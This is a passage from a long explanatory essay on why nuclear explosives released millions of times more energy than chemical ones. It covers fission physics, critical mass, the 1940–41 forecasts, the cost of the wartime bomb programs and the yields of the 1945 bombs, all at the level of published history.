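in millions of electronvolts, with *d* in *femtometres* (millionths of a billionth of a metre). Suppose that uranium splits into equal halves with 46 protons each. By the estimates of nuclear size current in 1939, each half had a radius of about 7.4 femtometres, so the centres of two touching halves were about 15 femtometres apart:

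$$U = \frac{1.44 \times 46^2}{15} \approx 203\ \text{million electronvolts}$$

As the fragments fly apart, this becomes energy of motion, and they heat whatever they run into.

The close agreement was partly luck, because physicists in 1939 thought nuclei were larger than they are. Fermat's Library's *Disintegration of uranium by neutrons*, an annotated version of the original article, repeats the calculation for barium and krypton with modern radii and gets 248 million electronvolts. The fragments' measured energy of motion is about 170 million. The modern calculation is too high because it assumes the fragments are round when they part, when they are actually stretched and their centres are nearer 18 femtometres apart. Neutrons and radiation carry the rest of the 200 million, part of it released later as the fragments decay.

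Fission releases energy because the protons in a uranium nucleus repel each other electrically. The strong force holds the nucleus together, and splitting it costs energy because more nucleons end up at a surface. In fusion, the strong force pulls the nuclei together and electrical repulsion is the obstacle. People often say that chemical explosives use the electromagnetic force and nuclear ones the strong force, and Grace offers this as a possible reason for the gap between them. That is a fair description of fusion but not of fission.

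The standard liquid-drop formula, which goes back to work by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in 1935, separates the effects of electrical repulsion and the strong force. When a uranium nucleus splits in half, its electrical energy falls by about 360 million electronvolts. The two halves have more surface than the original nucleus, and creating that surface against the strong force uses about 180 million of this. The remaining 180 million or so is released, so on this accounting all the energy of fission is electrical.

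### Where the factor of twenty million comes from

A TNT molecule has a mass of 227 units and releases about 10 electronvolts, as the arithmetic for chemical explosives showed. A uranium-235 nucleus has a mass of 235 and releases about 200 million. The masses are so close that the ratio per particle is almost the same as the ratio per kilogram:

$$\frac{200{,}000{,}000 / 235}{9.8 / 227} \approx 20\ \text{million}$$

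Chemical energy is also electrical, because it comes from rearranging electrons around nuclei. The same formula therefore applies to chemical and nuclear explosives, with different numbers. In a molecule, the relevant charges are single charges roughly a tenth of a nanometre, or 100,000 femtometres, apart. Their electrical energy is 1.44 million divided by 100,000, or about 14 electronvolts. Bond energies are a few electronvolts because electrons and nuclei are about this far apart.

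In fission the charges are 15 femtometres apart, nearly 7,000 times closer, which raises the energy by the same factor. Each fragment also carries 46 charges instead of one, which adds a factor of 46 × 46, or about 2,100. Together these factors give about 15 million. This rough estimate comes so close to 20 million by coincidence, because TNT's 10 electronvolts are the net result of breaking and forming many bonds. But it does show that the factor is in the millions because 92 positive charges are packed into a space thousands of times narrower than an atom.

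### The most that fission and fusion can give

A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.56 × 10²⁴ nuclei. If every nucleus split and released 200 million electronvolts, the total would be just under 20 kilotons. A bomb could not use all of this energy, because some comes out only as the fragments decay, over seconds to years, and some goes to neutrinos, which pass through almost anything. About 180 million electronvolts per fission are released at once, which makes 17 or 18 kilotons per kilogram.

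Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, gives 17 kilotons of TNT per kilogram for uranium-235 and 19 for plutonium. Smyth's second chapter, *Statement Of The Problem*, gives about 20,000 short tons of TNT per kilogram for uranium-235, or about 18 metric kilotons.

Wellerstein gives about 50 kilotons per kilogram for lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium and the usual fusion fuel. This is a cautious round number, because the ideal reaction, in which every lithium-6 nucleus combines with a deuterium nucleus to make two helium nuclei, would give about 64.

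The same energies can be stated as the share of the mass that disappears.

| Process | Share of mass converted | Energy (kilotons per kilogram) |
|---|---|---|
| TNT exploding | 1 part in 21 billion | 0.000001 |
| Radium decaying completely, over thousands of years | 1 part in 6,000 | 3.6 |
| Uranium-235, complete fission | 1 part in 1,100 | 17 to 20 |
| Lithium deuteride, complete fusion | 1 part in 430 | 50 |
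| Hydrogen turning into helium, as in the Sun | 1 part in 140 | about 150 |
| All of the mass | All | about 21,500 |

Even complete fission converts less than a thousandth of the uranium's mass into energy. The number of protons and neutrons stays the same, and the lost mass is part of what the nucleus had because of its electrical energy.

People disagree about how much credit Einstein's equation deserves. MathPages' *Cosmoclast versus Iconoclast* quotes Robert Serber, who lectured new arrivals at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory on the physics of the weapon. Serber wrote in 1992 that the theory of fission does not require relativity. MathPages replies that the equation holds for every reaction, including chemical ones, and that nuclear reactions merely release enough energy for the lost mass to be noticeable. Both points are sound. Frisch found the energy of fission without using *E* = *mc*²,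 while Meitner found it by applying the equation to Aston's masses. The equation gives the energy of a reaction if the masses before and after are known. It does not show how to make a nucleus split or explain why uranium loses so much more mass than TNT, which requires the electrical argument.

### Chain reaction and critical mass

A fission started by one neutron releases two or three new ones. Each of these can escape from the uranium, be absorbed by an impurity or by a uranium nucleus that doesn't split, or cause another fission. The chain reaction keeps going if, on average, at least one neutron from each fission causes another fission.

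If each fission causes an average of two more, the number of fissions doubles in every generation. After 80 doublings the total is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, nearly all the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium-235. In solid metal a generation takes about 10 billionths of a second, so all 80 take less than a millionth of a second. More than 99 per cent of the energy is released in the last seven generations.

Whether the reaction keeps going depends heavily on size. Neutrons escape through the surface, but fissions happen throughout the volume. Doubling the radius of a ball of uranium multiplies its surface by four and its volume by eight, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The *critical mass* is the amount at which the neutrons produced just balance those lost. Below it, any chain that starts soon dies out. A sphere has the lowest critical mass of any shape because it has the least surface for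 its volume, as Thomas and Raine note in the textbook chapter *Nuclear explosions*.

A bare sphere of nearly pure uranium-235 becomes critical at about 50 kilograms, when it is about 17 centimetres across. A heavy shell around the sphere can cut this critical mass to a third or less by bouncing some of the escaping neutrons back. Compressing the metal also lowers the critical mass, because the nuclei are closer together and a neutron is more likely to hit one on its way out. Doubling the density cuts the critical mass to a quarter.

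Natural uranium metal cannot explode at any size. Only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, and the uranium-238 slows neutrons and absorbs too many of them. Natural uranium can still sustain a slow chain reaction in a reactor, where a light material such as graphite slows the neutrons to speeds at which uranium-235 is much more likely to capture them. An explosive needs uranium-235 separated from the rest, or plutonium, which forms after uranium-238 absorbs a neutron.

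### What anyone could have foreseen

In 1903, Rutherford and Soddy estimated that radioactive change released up to a million times as much energy as any chemical reaction. Stuewer points out that the mass curves available by 1935, including von Weizsäcker's, already implied how much energy uranium would release if it split into two medium-sized nuclei. Nobody calculated it, because nobody thought a nucleus could split that way. Niels Bohr, who had done more than anyone to explain how nuclei react to neutrons, wrote in 1936 that a nucleus might explode if hit by a particle with about a thousand million electronvolts. A slow neutron carries a small fraction of one electronvolt. Frisch recalled that when he told Bohr about fission in January 1939, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

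Physicists could therefore have predicted the approximate size of the jump decades ahead, but they had no basis for predicting its date. That depended on whether some nucleus would split when hit by a neutron and release more neutrons, which theory could not settle in advance. Rutherford's scepticism in 1933 was reasonable given the experiments he had, but it was out of date a little over five years later.

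Bohr and Fermi discussed fission at a conference in Washington on 26 January 1939, where Fermi suggested that it might release neutrons. By mid-February four American laboratories had confirmed that uranium splits. In March Fermi told US Navy representatives that an explosive might be possible. That spring, teams in Paris and New York found that fission releases extra neutrons. Smyth counts nearly a hundred papers on fission by early December.

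They still lacked a reliable figure for the critical mass. In the summer of 1940, the usual estimates for a uranium-235 bomb ranged from one to a hundred kilograms, and nobody had yet separated the isotopes of any element except hydrogen on a large scale. According to *Statement Of The Problem*, the critical size seemed quite likely to be too large for practical use, and many scientists felt instinctively that atomic power might never come.

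## The wartime bomb programs and what they spent, 1940 to 1949

The estimate that started the first serious bomb program was below even that range. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch, then at the University of Birmingham, asked the theoretical physicist Rudolf Peierls what would happen if someone had a large lump of pure uranium-235. Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass a few months earlier but had not put any numbers into it. With rough numbers, the formula gave 600 grams. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, puts the modern value at about 46 kilograms.

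Most of the error arose because Frisch and Peierls overestimated how readily a fast neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus. They therefore expected a neutron to travel only 2.6 centimetres through the metal before causing a fission, and the critical radius is proportional to that distance. The real radius is about four times the 2.1 centimetres they calculated. Because mass rises with the cube of the radius, their critical mass was more than seventy times too small.

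### The forecasts of 1940 and 1941

Frisch and Peierls (1940) were right about the speed of the reaction, which mattered more. Most proposals for a chain reaction relied on slow neutrons, which split uranium-235 more easily. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, a secret paper for the British government, they calculated that a slow-neutron reaction would need at least a ten-thousandth of a second to multiply. By then the uranium would have heated up, burst its container and flown apart, releasing only about as much energy as ordinary high explosive. Fast neutrons in pure uranium-235 would multiply some 25,000 times faster, so much of the metal could split before it expanded.

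Frisch and Peierls calculated that a 4.7-kilogram sphere would yield nearly 10 kilotons, a tenth of the energy in the uranium. A one-kilogram bomb would yield only about 20 tons, roughly 500 times less than a five-kilogram one. They estimated that 100,000 tubes, each a metre and a half long, could separate 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. They gave no price, but their summary for officials called the cost "certainly not prohibitive".

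The British government set up a committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, to check the idea. By their own account, its members began with more scepticism than belief. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in July that about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would make a bomb with the destructive effect of 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant producing a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost about £5 million ($20 million at the wartime exchange rate), and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

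*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) attributes different figures to the committee: a yield of 3,600 tons of TNT and an output of ten bombs a year. The two yields may differ because one counts total energy and the other destructive effect. The committee's opening statement, however, gives an output of three bombs a month.

That November a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences (1941) estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that each kilogram would release the energy of about 300 tons of TNT. The committee thought that such a fast explosion would waste much of this energy as heat, so each kilogram would do only as much damage as 30 tons of TNT, though it knew that a British calculation had given a different result. It expected bombs in three or four years if the country made every possible effort.

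| | Uranium-235 per bomb | Yield in TNT | Cost of separation plant | First bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 1 to 5 kg | About 20 tons to several thousand tons | No figure | No date |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | 11 kg | 1,800 tons | $20 million | End of 1943 |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg | 300 tons per kg of uranium-235 | $50 million to $100 million | Late 1944 to late 1945 |
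| Hiroshima bomb | About 51 kg | About 15,000 tons | At least $870 million | August 1945 |

These forecasts got the size of the jump about right. The MAUD Committee expected the gun that would fire the two pieces of uranium together to weigh no more than a ton, which implies a bomb roughly 1,800 times as destructive as its own weight of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb released about 4,500 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT. The Academy's figure of 300 tons of TNT per kilogram of uranium-235 almost exactly matches the Hiroshima bomb, though this must have been partly luck, since the committee allowed a fiftyfold range for the mass.

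The MAUD Committee greatly underestimated the cost. Ord calculates that the American separation plants cost more than 40 times the committee's figure to build and about 70 times its figure per bomb to run. The Hiroshima bomb used about five times as much uranium-235 as the committee expected, but that does not explain the error in the cost of the plant. At the end of the war the American plants were producing enough for one such bomb every two months, or a little under a kilogram a day, which is about what the committee had hoped to get for $20 million.

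### Why the forecasts moved governments

Frisch and Peierls argued that Britain could not wait for news of a German bomb before starting work on its own, because no shelter would protect people on a large scale and the only effective answer was the threat of a similar bomb. The MAUD Committee added that the effort would not be wasted if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because no country would risk being without such a weapon. It expected the bomb to be cheaper than ordinary explosives per unit of energy released, but cared more about the concentrated destruction, the effect on morale and the bombing flights it would save.

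A forecast of a very large jump can also hold up despite very large errors. The Academy's committee left the mass of the bomb uncertain by a factor of fifty and called the question one of no major importance, since either answer meant a weapon far beyond anything in use. An error of a factor of two would have ruined the case for a chemical explosive predicted to be 20 per cent better than TNT.

The low cost estimates must have helped, because neither government had to approve a two-billion-dollar project in 1941. The Academy's figures add up to between $80 million and $130 million, less than a tenth of what the United States eventually spent, and its committee wanted only "some millions of dollars" immediately. The MAUD Committee expected no really large spending until engineers had tested a small model of the plant.

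American officials were slow to act. President Roosevelt received a letter about uranium from Albert Einstein in October 1939, but the country spent only about $15 million on the subject over the next three years. Ord blames Lyman Briggs, head of the government's uranium committee, who filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, head of physics at Birmingham, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told the Californian physicist Ernest Lawrence what the report contained.

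The report had reached more senior people by another route. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, says that the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant received a draft in July 1941. According to the US Energy Department's OSTI history, Bush then asked for the Academy's November study, partly to check the British results. His request fits poorly with Ord's inclusion of him among the people who held the program back.

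Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project from September 1942, called that help useful but not vital. However, he also wrote that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

### Six programs

Scientists in six countries worked on nuclear energy with at least some thought of a weapon.

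| Program | People | Money | Main decisions | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1939–40 | A few physicists in Paris | Laboratory scale | Published its chain-reaction results; chose heavy water for a reactor | Key members fled to Britain in June 1940 |
| Britain | University groups and industrial firms | Never built the £5 million plant | Backed a bomb in August 1941; joined the American project in August 1943 | First test in October 1952 |
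| United States | About 125,000 at peak, about half a million in all | $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 | Committed fully in September 1942; tried every route at once | First test in July 1945 |
| Germany | Several dozen scientists | Around 8 million Reichsmarks, some $2 million | Rejected graphite; decided in 1942 not to expand | A reactor close to a chain reaction in early 1945 |
| Soviet Union | About 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943; perhaps 600,000 people by the first bomb | No reliable figure | Cut back in 1941; resumed in 1943; expanded greatly after Hiroshima | First test in August 1949 |
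| Japan | About 100 researchers | Laboratory scale | Began in 1941, with separate army and navy projects | Found little uranium and separated no useful amount |

The French group, under Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was among the leaders in 1939. In April it published a measurement showing that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction, although Leo Szilard had asked it not to publish. In May Francis Perrin, a member of the group, published a critical mass of 44 tons, or 13 tons with a surrounding shell to reflect neutrons. Perrin was calculating for ordinary uranium oxide, although Ord gives this as a figure for uranium-235. An air force would have had little use for a bomb of that size. The estimate of 600 grams for pure uranium-235 shows how much depended on considering the isotope by itself.

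The Soviet program had official standing from 1939 but lost its priority when Germany invaded in 1941. Soviet physicists had also given up on a reactor. They had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and a *moderator*, the light material that slows the neutrons, and calculated correctly that this would need enriched uranium. Lumps of ordinary uranium spaced in a lattice work much better. In 1943 they learned from spies that the Americans and British were using ordinary uranium, and almost at once they worked out the lattice arrangement themselves.

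### Germany after 1942

Germany started early and was not far behind in reactor physics. Officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April 1939, and the war office began a project immediately afterwards. By July 1940 German physicists had worked out that a reactor would make a new element suitable for a bomb. In April 1942 they built a test reactor that produced more neutrons than they put in, three months before the Americans did.

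Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, recognised after the war that this had been the moment to ask for a large program, but he and his colleagues did not ask for one. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that the physicists told him in 1942 to expect nothing for three or four years, and that he abandoned the bomb project because the war would be over by then. The Academy's committee had given the American government the same estimate a few months earlier.

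The two governments could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from it. The United States had factories out of reach of enemy bombers, a growing economy and good reason to expect a long war. Germany was fighting the Soviet Union and needed weapons it could use soon. Germany did have money for large projects. Ord says it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb, though the comparison depends heavily on how one converts Reichsmarks and values forced labour. But the army could test a rocket, watch it fail and improve it, while a bomb program could not test a weapon until it had a critical mass.

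Technical mistakes also slowed the reactor work. German physicists wrongly rejected graphite as a moderator, probably because they had tested impure samples. They had to rely on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They arranged most of their reactors in layers and tried a lattice only in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. An accident had also destroyed a prototype. The evidence suggests they never considered a fast-neutron bomb.

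The Nazi government had driven away many of the people who might have caught these errors. Half of the German nuclear physicists cited in the literature before 1933 emigrated, and so did 14 physicists and chemists who had won or would win Nobel prizes. Some historians ask whether Heisenberg held back deliberately. The record of his conversations in British captivity is evidence against a well-planned deception, because he at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima.

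### Two billion dollars

The American program became known as the Manhattan Project because its first headquarters were in New York. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending to the end of 1945 at $1,889,604,000 in the dollars of the time. Ord's figure of $1.83 billion covers spending only up to August 1945 but includes $76 million that the air force spent on aircraft and training. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944. Spending in 1944 was about 0.4 per cent of that year's national output, and total spending equalled about 0.75 per cent of one year's output.

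Grace's 2015 post on the causes of the jump gives the cost as "nominal $19Bn", which is ten times too high. She also describes it as roughly 1 per cent of American output in 1943, which is about right for $1.9 billion, whereas $19 billion would have been more than 9 per cent. The error looks like a misplaced decimal point.

Even the correct figure was huge for an untested weapon, but it equaled only about nine days of American war spending. The country spent more on small-arms ammunition and three times as much on tanks.

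The usual figure for the Manhattan Project's peak workforce is 125,310 people in June 1944, which Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, takes from a once-secret personnel report. This was about one in every 500 American workers, and it leaves out several thousand soldiers. The total number hired was much larger because turnover was high. Builders at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, left at an average rate of 20 per cent a month, some because of illness and others because of the living conditions. Contractors hired about 610,000 people by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of these joined before the war ended, assuming steady turnover and counting anyone hired twice as two people.

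Brookings divides the money as follows:

| Site or activity | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee: gaseous diffusion plant | 512 | 27% |
| Oak Ridge: electromagnetic plant | 478 | 25% |
| Oak Ridge: thermal diffusion plant | 16 | 1% |
| Oak Ridge: headquarters and utilities | 156 | 8% |
| Oak Ridge: laboratories, with a trial plutonium reactor | 27 | 1% |
| Hanford: plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
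| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico: bomb design | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

The three uranium separation plants cost just over $1 billion, more than half the total. Hanford and the trial reactor's laboratories cost about $417 million. Los Alamos, the best-known part of the project, accounted for 4 per cent of the spending and employed a couple of thousand people.

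### Why the material cost more than the design

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave the same way in chemical reactions, so a factory has to separate them by their slight difference in weight. In gaseous diffusion, the method the MAUD Committee had recommended, pumps force a gas of uranium and fluorine through a barrier with very fine holes. Molecules with uranium-235 have a mass of 349 units and the others 352. The lighter ones move slightly faster and get through slightly more often, and the advantage is at best the square root of the ratio of the masses:

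$$\sqrt{352/349} \approx 1.0043$$

Each pass through a barrier therefore raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by less than half a per cent. Natural uranium has about one atom of uranium-235 for every 139 of uranium-238. Uranium that is 90 per cent uranium-235 has nine for every one, a ratio about 1,240 times higher. The number of stages needed is at least

$$\frac{\ln 1240}{\ln 1.0043} \approx 1{,}660$$

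and the plant at Oak Ridge had nearly 3,000. Every stage needed pumps, coolers and barriers that could withstand a corrosive gas. Building the plant accounted for 89 per cent of its cost, and running it for only 11.

The electromagnetic plant worked on the same principle as Aston's mass spectrograph, with magnets steering the two isotopes into different collectors. It was the easiest method to get working but the most expensive per unit of separation. Thermal diffusion, which Frisch and Peierls had proposed, could not reach weapons grade but was efficient for the first step of enrichment. Late in the war the engineers realised that each method worked best at a different level of enrichment, so they connected the plants in series.

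Plutonium avoided this problem because it is a different element from uranium, so chemists could separate the two. By Ord's reckoning, the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. The plutonium bomb was harder to design. Reactor-made plutonium contains an isotope that releases stray neutrons, which would set off a gun-type bomb too early, so Los Alamos had to learn to compress the metal with explosives. This was probably the project's hardest scientific problem, but it took a few thousand people, including some very good physicists, to solve it, while separating uranium took tens of thousands of people and a small city.

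Spending is a poor measure of how difficult the science was. Ord distinguishes progress through insight from progress through what he calls "grind", and notes that all the scientific work took only 8 per cent of the budget. An estimate he obtained from the Atomic Heritage Foundation puts the number of scientists involved at between 6,000 and 10,000. A government could hire more builders but could not train more first-rate physicists during the war, and radar research also needed them.

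The Soviet program is good evidence that obtaining the nuclear material was the slower part of building a bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs had given Moscow a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb by October 1945, yet the first Soviet test came almost four years later. In between, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors, and build plants to extract the plutonium. Igor Kurchatov, who led the program, said that uranium taken from defeated Germany brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year.

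Few countries could compete in the 1940s, largely because few could afford the plants. Britain had some of the world's best physics but gave up on building its own plants during the war. The United States and Britain also bought up about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. This slowed the Soviets, but low-grade ore is too common for it to have worked for long.

Part of the high cost came from the methods available in 1943 for enriching uranium. Gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium compound so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall, are about 50 times as efficient. American engineers tried them during the war, ran into trouble and gave up. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made them work with fairly minor changes, using engineering that already existed. Ord concludes that a wartime centrifuge was possible and that the designers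 had committed too early to one layout. The barrier to building a bomb was therefore partly that engineers had not yet thought of a workable design, and it later fell.

### Why the spending and the jump came together

Explosives improved very slowly, then one country spent an enormous amount and they improved very fast. Grace finds it odd that the spending and the jump in power came together, because the size of the jump came from nuclear physics and would have been the same for a cheap program.

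The war explains the hurry to build the first bomb, which would surely have come later without it. The war made every weapon more valuable, and the fear of a German bomb brought many scientists into the American and British projects. But the war also led the Soviet Union to cut its program in 1941 and Germany to keep its own small in 1942. Heavy spending on nuclear weapons did not require a war, since the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all paid for bombs in peacetime.

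Governments seem to have spent more when the payoff was visible and they believed they could get it. American spending rose sharply after the forecasts of 1941. Soviet spending rose after spies reported in 1942 that other countries were working on a bomb, and again immediately after Hiroshima. Ord compares a government before 1945 to a bidder in an auction where even the losers pay. A state that spent too little would lose the money and get no weapon. Hiroshima removed the main reason to hold back, because it proved that enough spending would produce a bomb.

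Grace suggests that the bomb had a large minimum price. Below the critical mass there is no explosion, so no country could begin with a weak nuclear bomb and improve it over decades. She compares the bomb to toothpaste sold only in large buckets, which people will buy if there are no tubes. The MAUD Committee had similarly warned in 1941 that nobody could test the principle on a small scale.

Nuclear weapons can have a low total yield, as a reader of Grace's post objected. Frisch and Peierls had described a bomb of about 20 tons, and a bomb made from poor plutonium can fizzle with a small fraction of its intended yield. The American Davy Crockett of the 1960s yielded as little as 10 tons of TNT, though at about 35 kilograms it still released nearly 300 times the energy of its own weight in TNT. But a weak bomb saves little of the main expense, because it still needs roughly a critical mass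 of uranium or plutonium, so a country that had paid for the material had good reason to seek the full yield.

The minimum cost was well below $2 billion, however. A project that pursued only plutonium might have cost about $700 million, or 37 per cent of the total. That figure includes Hanford, the trial reactor's laboratories, Los Alamos, research, overhead and all the special materials in the table. Nobody could have known in 1942 that plutonium alone was the right choice, and Ord suspects that the Americans would have abandoned it if they had foreseen how hard it would be to detonate.

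The wartime programs paid for several methods at once so that one failure would not delay the bomb. This explains most of the difference between the minimum cost of a bomb and the actual cost of the first ones. Grace suggests that because the weapon was so powerful, it was worth paying to get it sooner until the extra expense had used up most of its advantage over older bombs. She notes that later programs in other countries were much cheaper.

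Ord takes the timing of the two bombs as a sign of how well the parallel effort worked, because they fell three days apart after three years of work. The dates of use make the two routes look a little closer in timing than they were, since the plutonium design had already exploded in a test on 16 July, three weeks before Hiroshima. Still, both routes finished within about a month of each other, and either alone would have given the United States a bomb in the summer of 1945.

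The money mostly made the bomb available sooner. Wartime spending on RDX had multiplied production but added little to the energy in each kilogram, and spending on uranium plants did not change the energy of fission. A poorer or more patient government would have reached a similar jump some years later. As Grace says, it was still a coincidence that Hahn discovered fission in December 1938, nine months before war broke out.

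### How long the lead lasted

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Groves had expected the Soviets to take as long as twenty years. Bush and Conant had been much closer in 1944, when they told the secretary of war that a capable country could catch up in three or four years.

Spying shortened the American lead over the Soviet Union by one or two years, according to the estimates Ord cites, so without it the lead might have been five or six years. Soviet agents collected about 10,000 typed pages. Official publications also helped the Soviet program. The first edition of the Smyth report, which the US government released in August 1945, had a sentence about a process by which a reactor's own waste products can shut it down. Officials cut the sentence from the next edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two versions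 line by line noticed the deletion.

Britain first tested a nuclear weapon in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. India tested a device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons but probably had them by the late 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

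The high price of fissile material better explains why so few countries had nuclear weapons in 1950 than why only nine have them now. Centrifuges have made enrichment far cheaper, and basic bomb designs are no longer secret. Dozens of countries have the industry to build a bomb, but most have signed a treaty promising not to.

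## The first bombs and how much of their energy was released, 1945

By the end of June 1945 the Manhattan Project had produced enough plutonium for one nuclear device. Los Alamos exploded it on a steel tower in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, in a test code-named Trinity. On 6 August an American bomber dropped Little Boy, a uranium bomb, on Hiroshima, and three days later another dropped Fat Man on Nagasaki. Fat Man was a plutonium bomb of the same design as the Trinity device, with a case added so that an aircraft could drop it.

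Before the Trinity test, physicists knew how much energy complete fission would release, but not how much of it a real bomb would release before blowing itself apart.

### What the scientists expected

Most of the people building the Trinity device underestimated its yield. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory, the test's planners assumed a yield between 100 and 10,000 tons of TNT and made safety arrangements for up to 20,000. Six days before the test, they thought 4,000 tons was the most probable yield. They expected Little Boy to be the more powerful bomb.

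Scientists at the laboratory also ran a betting pool on the yield. The table lists some of the guesses and converts each to energy per kilogram, using Fat Man's weight of about 4,670 kilograms.

| Guess or plan | Yield (tons of TNT) | Energy per kilogram (TNT = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest yield in the test plans | 100 | 21 |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of Los Alamos | 200 or 300 | 43 or 64 |
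| George Kistiakowsky, head of the explosives work | about 1,000 | 210 |
| Most probable yield, 10 July | 4,000 | 860 |
| Hans Bethe, head of the theoretical division | 8,000 | 1,700 |
| Isidor Rabi, consultant | 18,000 | 3,900 |
| Edward Teller, physicist | 45,000 | 9,600 |
| Actual result | 21,000 to 25,000 | 4,500 to 5,300 |

Oppenheimer guessed 200 tons, according to Atomic Archive. Science Musings (1992), a newspaper column that draws on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, puts his guess at 300. The bets are weak evidence of what people believed. Rabi won, but he chose 18,000 only because he entered late and others had taken the low numbers. Kistiakowsky's bet seems to have been sincere, though. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, he recalls that he had no confidence in the physicists' calculations of the yield. He was more confident in his own explosives, and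 bet Oppenheimer six or seven hundred dollars against ten that there would be at least some nuclear reaction.

The planners' figure of 4,000 tons is better evidence, and it was too low by a factor of five or six. Some scientists bet on a complete failure, but even Oppenheimer's bet of 200 tons meant that the device would release about forty times the energy of its own weight in TNT, far more per kilogram than any chemical bomb.

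### How large the explosions were

Los Alamos has revised the Trinity yield upwards more than once. Hutterer (2022) reports in *Revising Trinity* that the official figure was 18.6 kilotons in 1945 and 21 kilotons from 1963. Chemists at the laboratory have since re-examined trinitite, the greenish glass that formed when the explosion melted the desert floor. Fission produces short-lived forms of zirconium that decay into molybdenum, so the glass contains a few hundredths of a per cent more of certain molybdenum isotopes than ordinary soil. The chemists used this excess to calculate how much plutonium had split. In a 2021 assessment, they estimated the yield at 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2. The official figure is still 21 kilotons, according to an article on the history website Bunk.

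The standard study of the bombs dropped on Japan is Malik (1985), *Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki nuclear explosions*. Malik puts Nagasaki at 21 kilotons, to within 10 per cent. This figure relies on other explosions of the same design, which RERF, the foundation in Japan that studies the survivors' health, identifies as Trinity and two tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946. If Trinity really yielded 24.8 kilotons, the Nagasaki figure may also need to rise. That would lift Fat Man from about 4,500 times the energy of TNT per kilogram to about 5,300 times, a small change compared with the jump from chemical explosives.

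The yield at Hiroshima is less certain because Los Alamos had never tested Little Boy's design. President Truman announced 20 kilotons, which physicists at Los Alamos knew was too high, according to Physics Today's *Hiroshima bomb's explosive yield less than reported*. He may have been relying on the Trinity result, which came from a different type of bomb. Malik compared the heat and blast damage in the two cities and got about 15 kilotons for Hiroshima. Two kinds of radiation measurement also gave about 15, while pressure gauges dropped by parachute gave 16 or 17. He settled on 15 kilotons, give or take 20 per cent, so Little Boy released between 2,700 and 4,100 times as much energy as its own weight in TNT would have.

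| | Trinity device | Little Boy | Fat Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield (kilotons) | 21 official; 24.8 in the 2021 assessment | 15 | 21 |
| Total weight (kg) | About 3,300, without a bomb case | 4,400 | 4,670 |
| Fissile material | About 6.2 kg of plutonium | 64 kg of enriched uranium | 6.2 kg of plutonium |
| Amount that fissioned (kg) | 1.1 to 1.3 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| Efficiency | 18 to 21% | 1.4% | 18% |
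| Yield-to-weight ratio (kt/kg) | Not a finished weapon | 0.0034 | 0.0045 |

The weight of the Trinity device is an estimate, equal to Fat Man's weight minus the weight of its case. Each efficiency is the yield divided by the energy of complete fission, which is 17 kilotons per kilogram for uranium-235 and 19 for plutonium. Wellerstein gives slightly lower figures of about 1.3 per cent for Little Boy and 15 per cent for Fat Man. The plutonium figures in the table are probably a little high, because some of the energy came from uranium around the core. Little Boy's figure counts all 64 kilograms of its uranium, of which only about 51 kilograms was uranium-235. About 1.7 per cent of that uranium-235 fissioned.

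### From 17 million to a few thousand

Complete fission of uranium-235 releases about 17 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, yet Little Boy managed only about 3,400 times. Most of the bomb was not uranium. Only 64 of its 4,400 kilograms were, so the advantage has to be divided by 69, which leaves about 247,000. And most of the uranium did not fission. Only one part in 72 did, which brings the figure down to about 3,400:

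$$17{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{64}{4{,}400} \times \frac{0.88}{64} \approx 3{,}400$$

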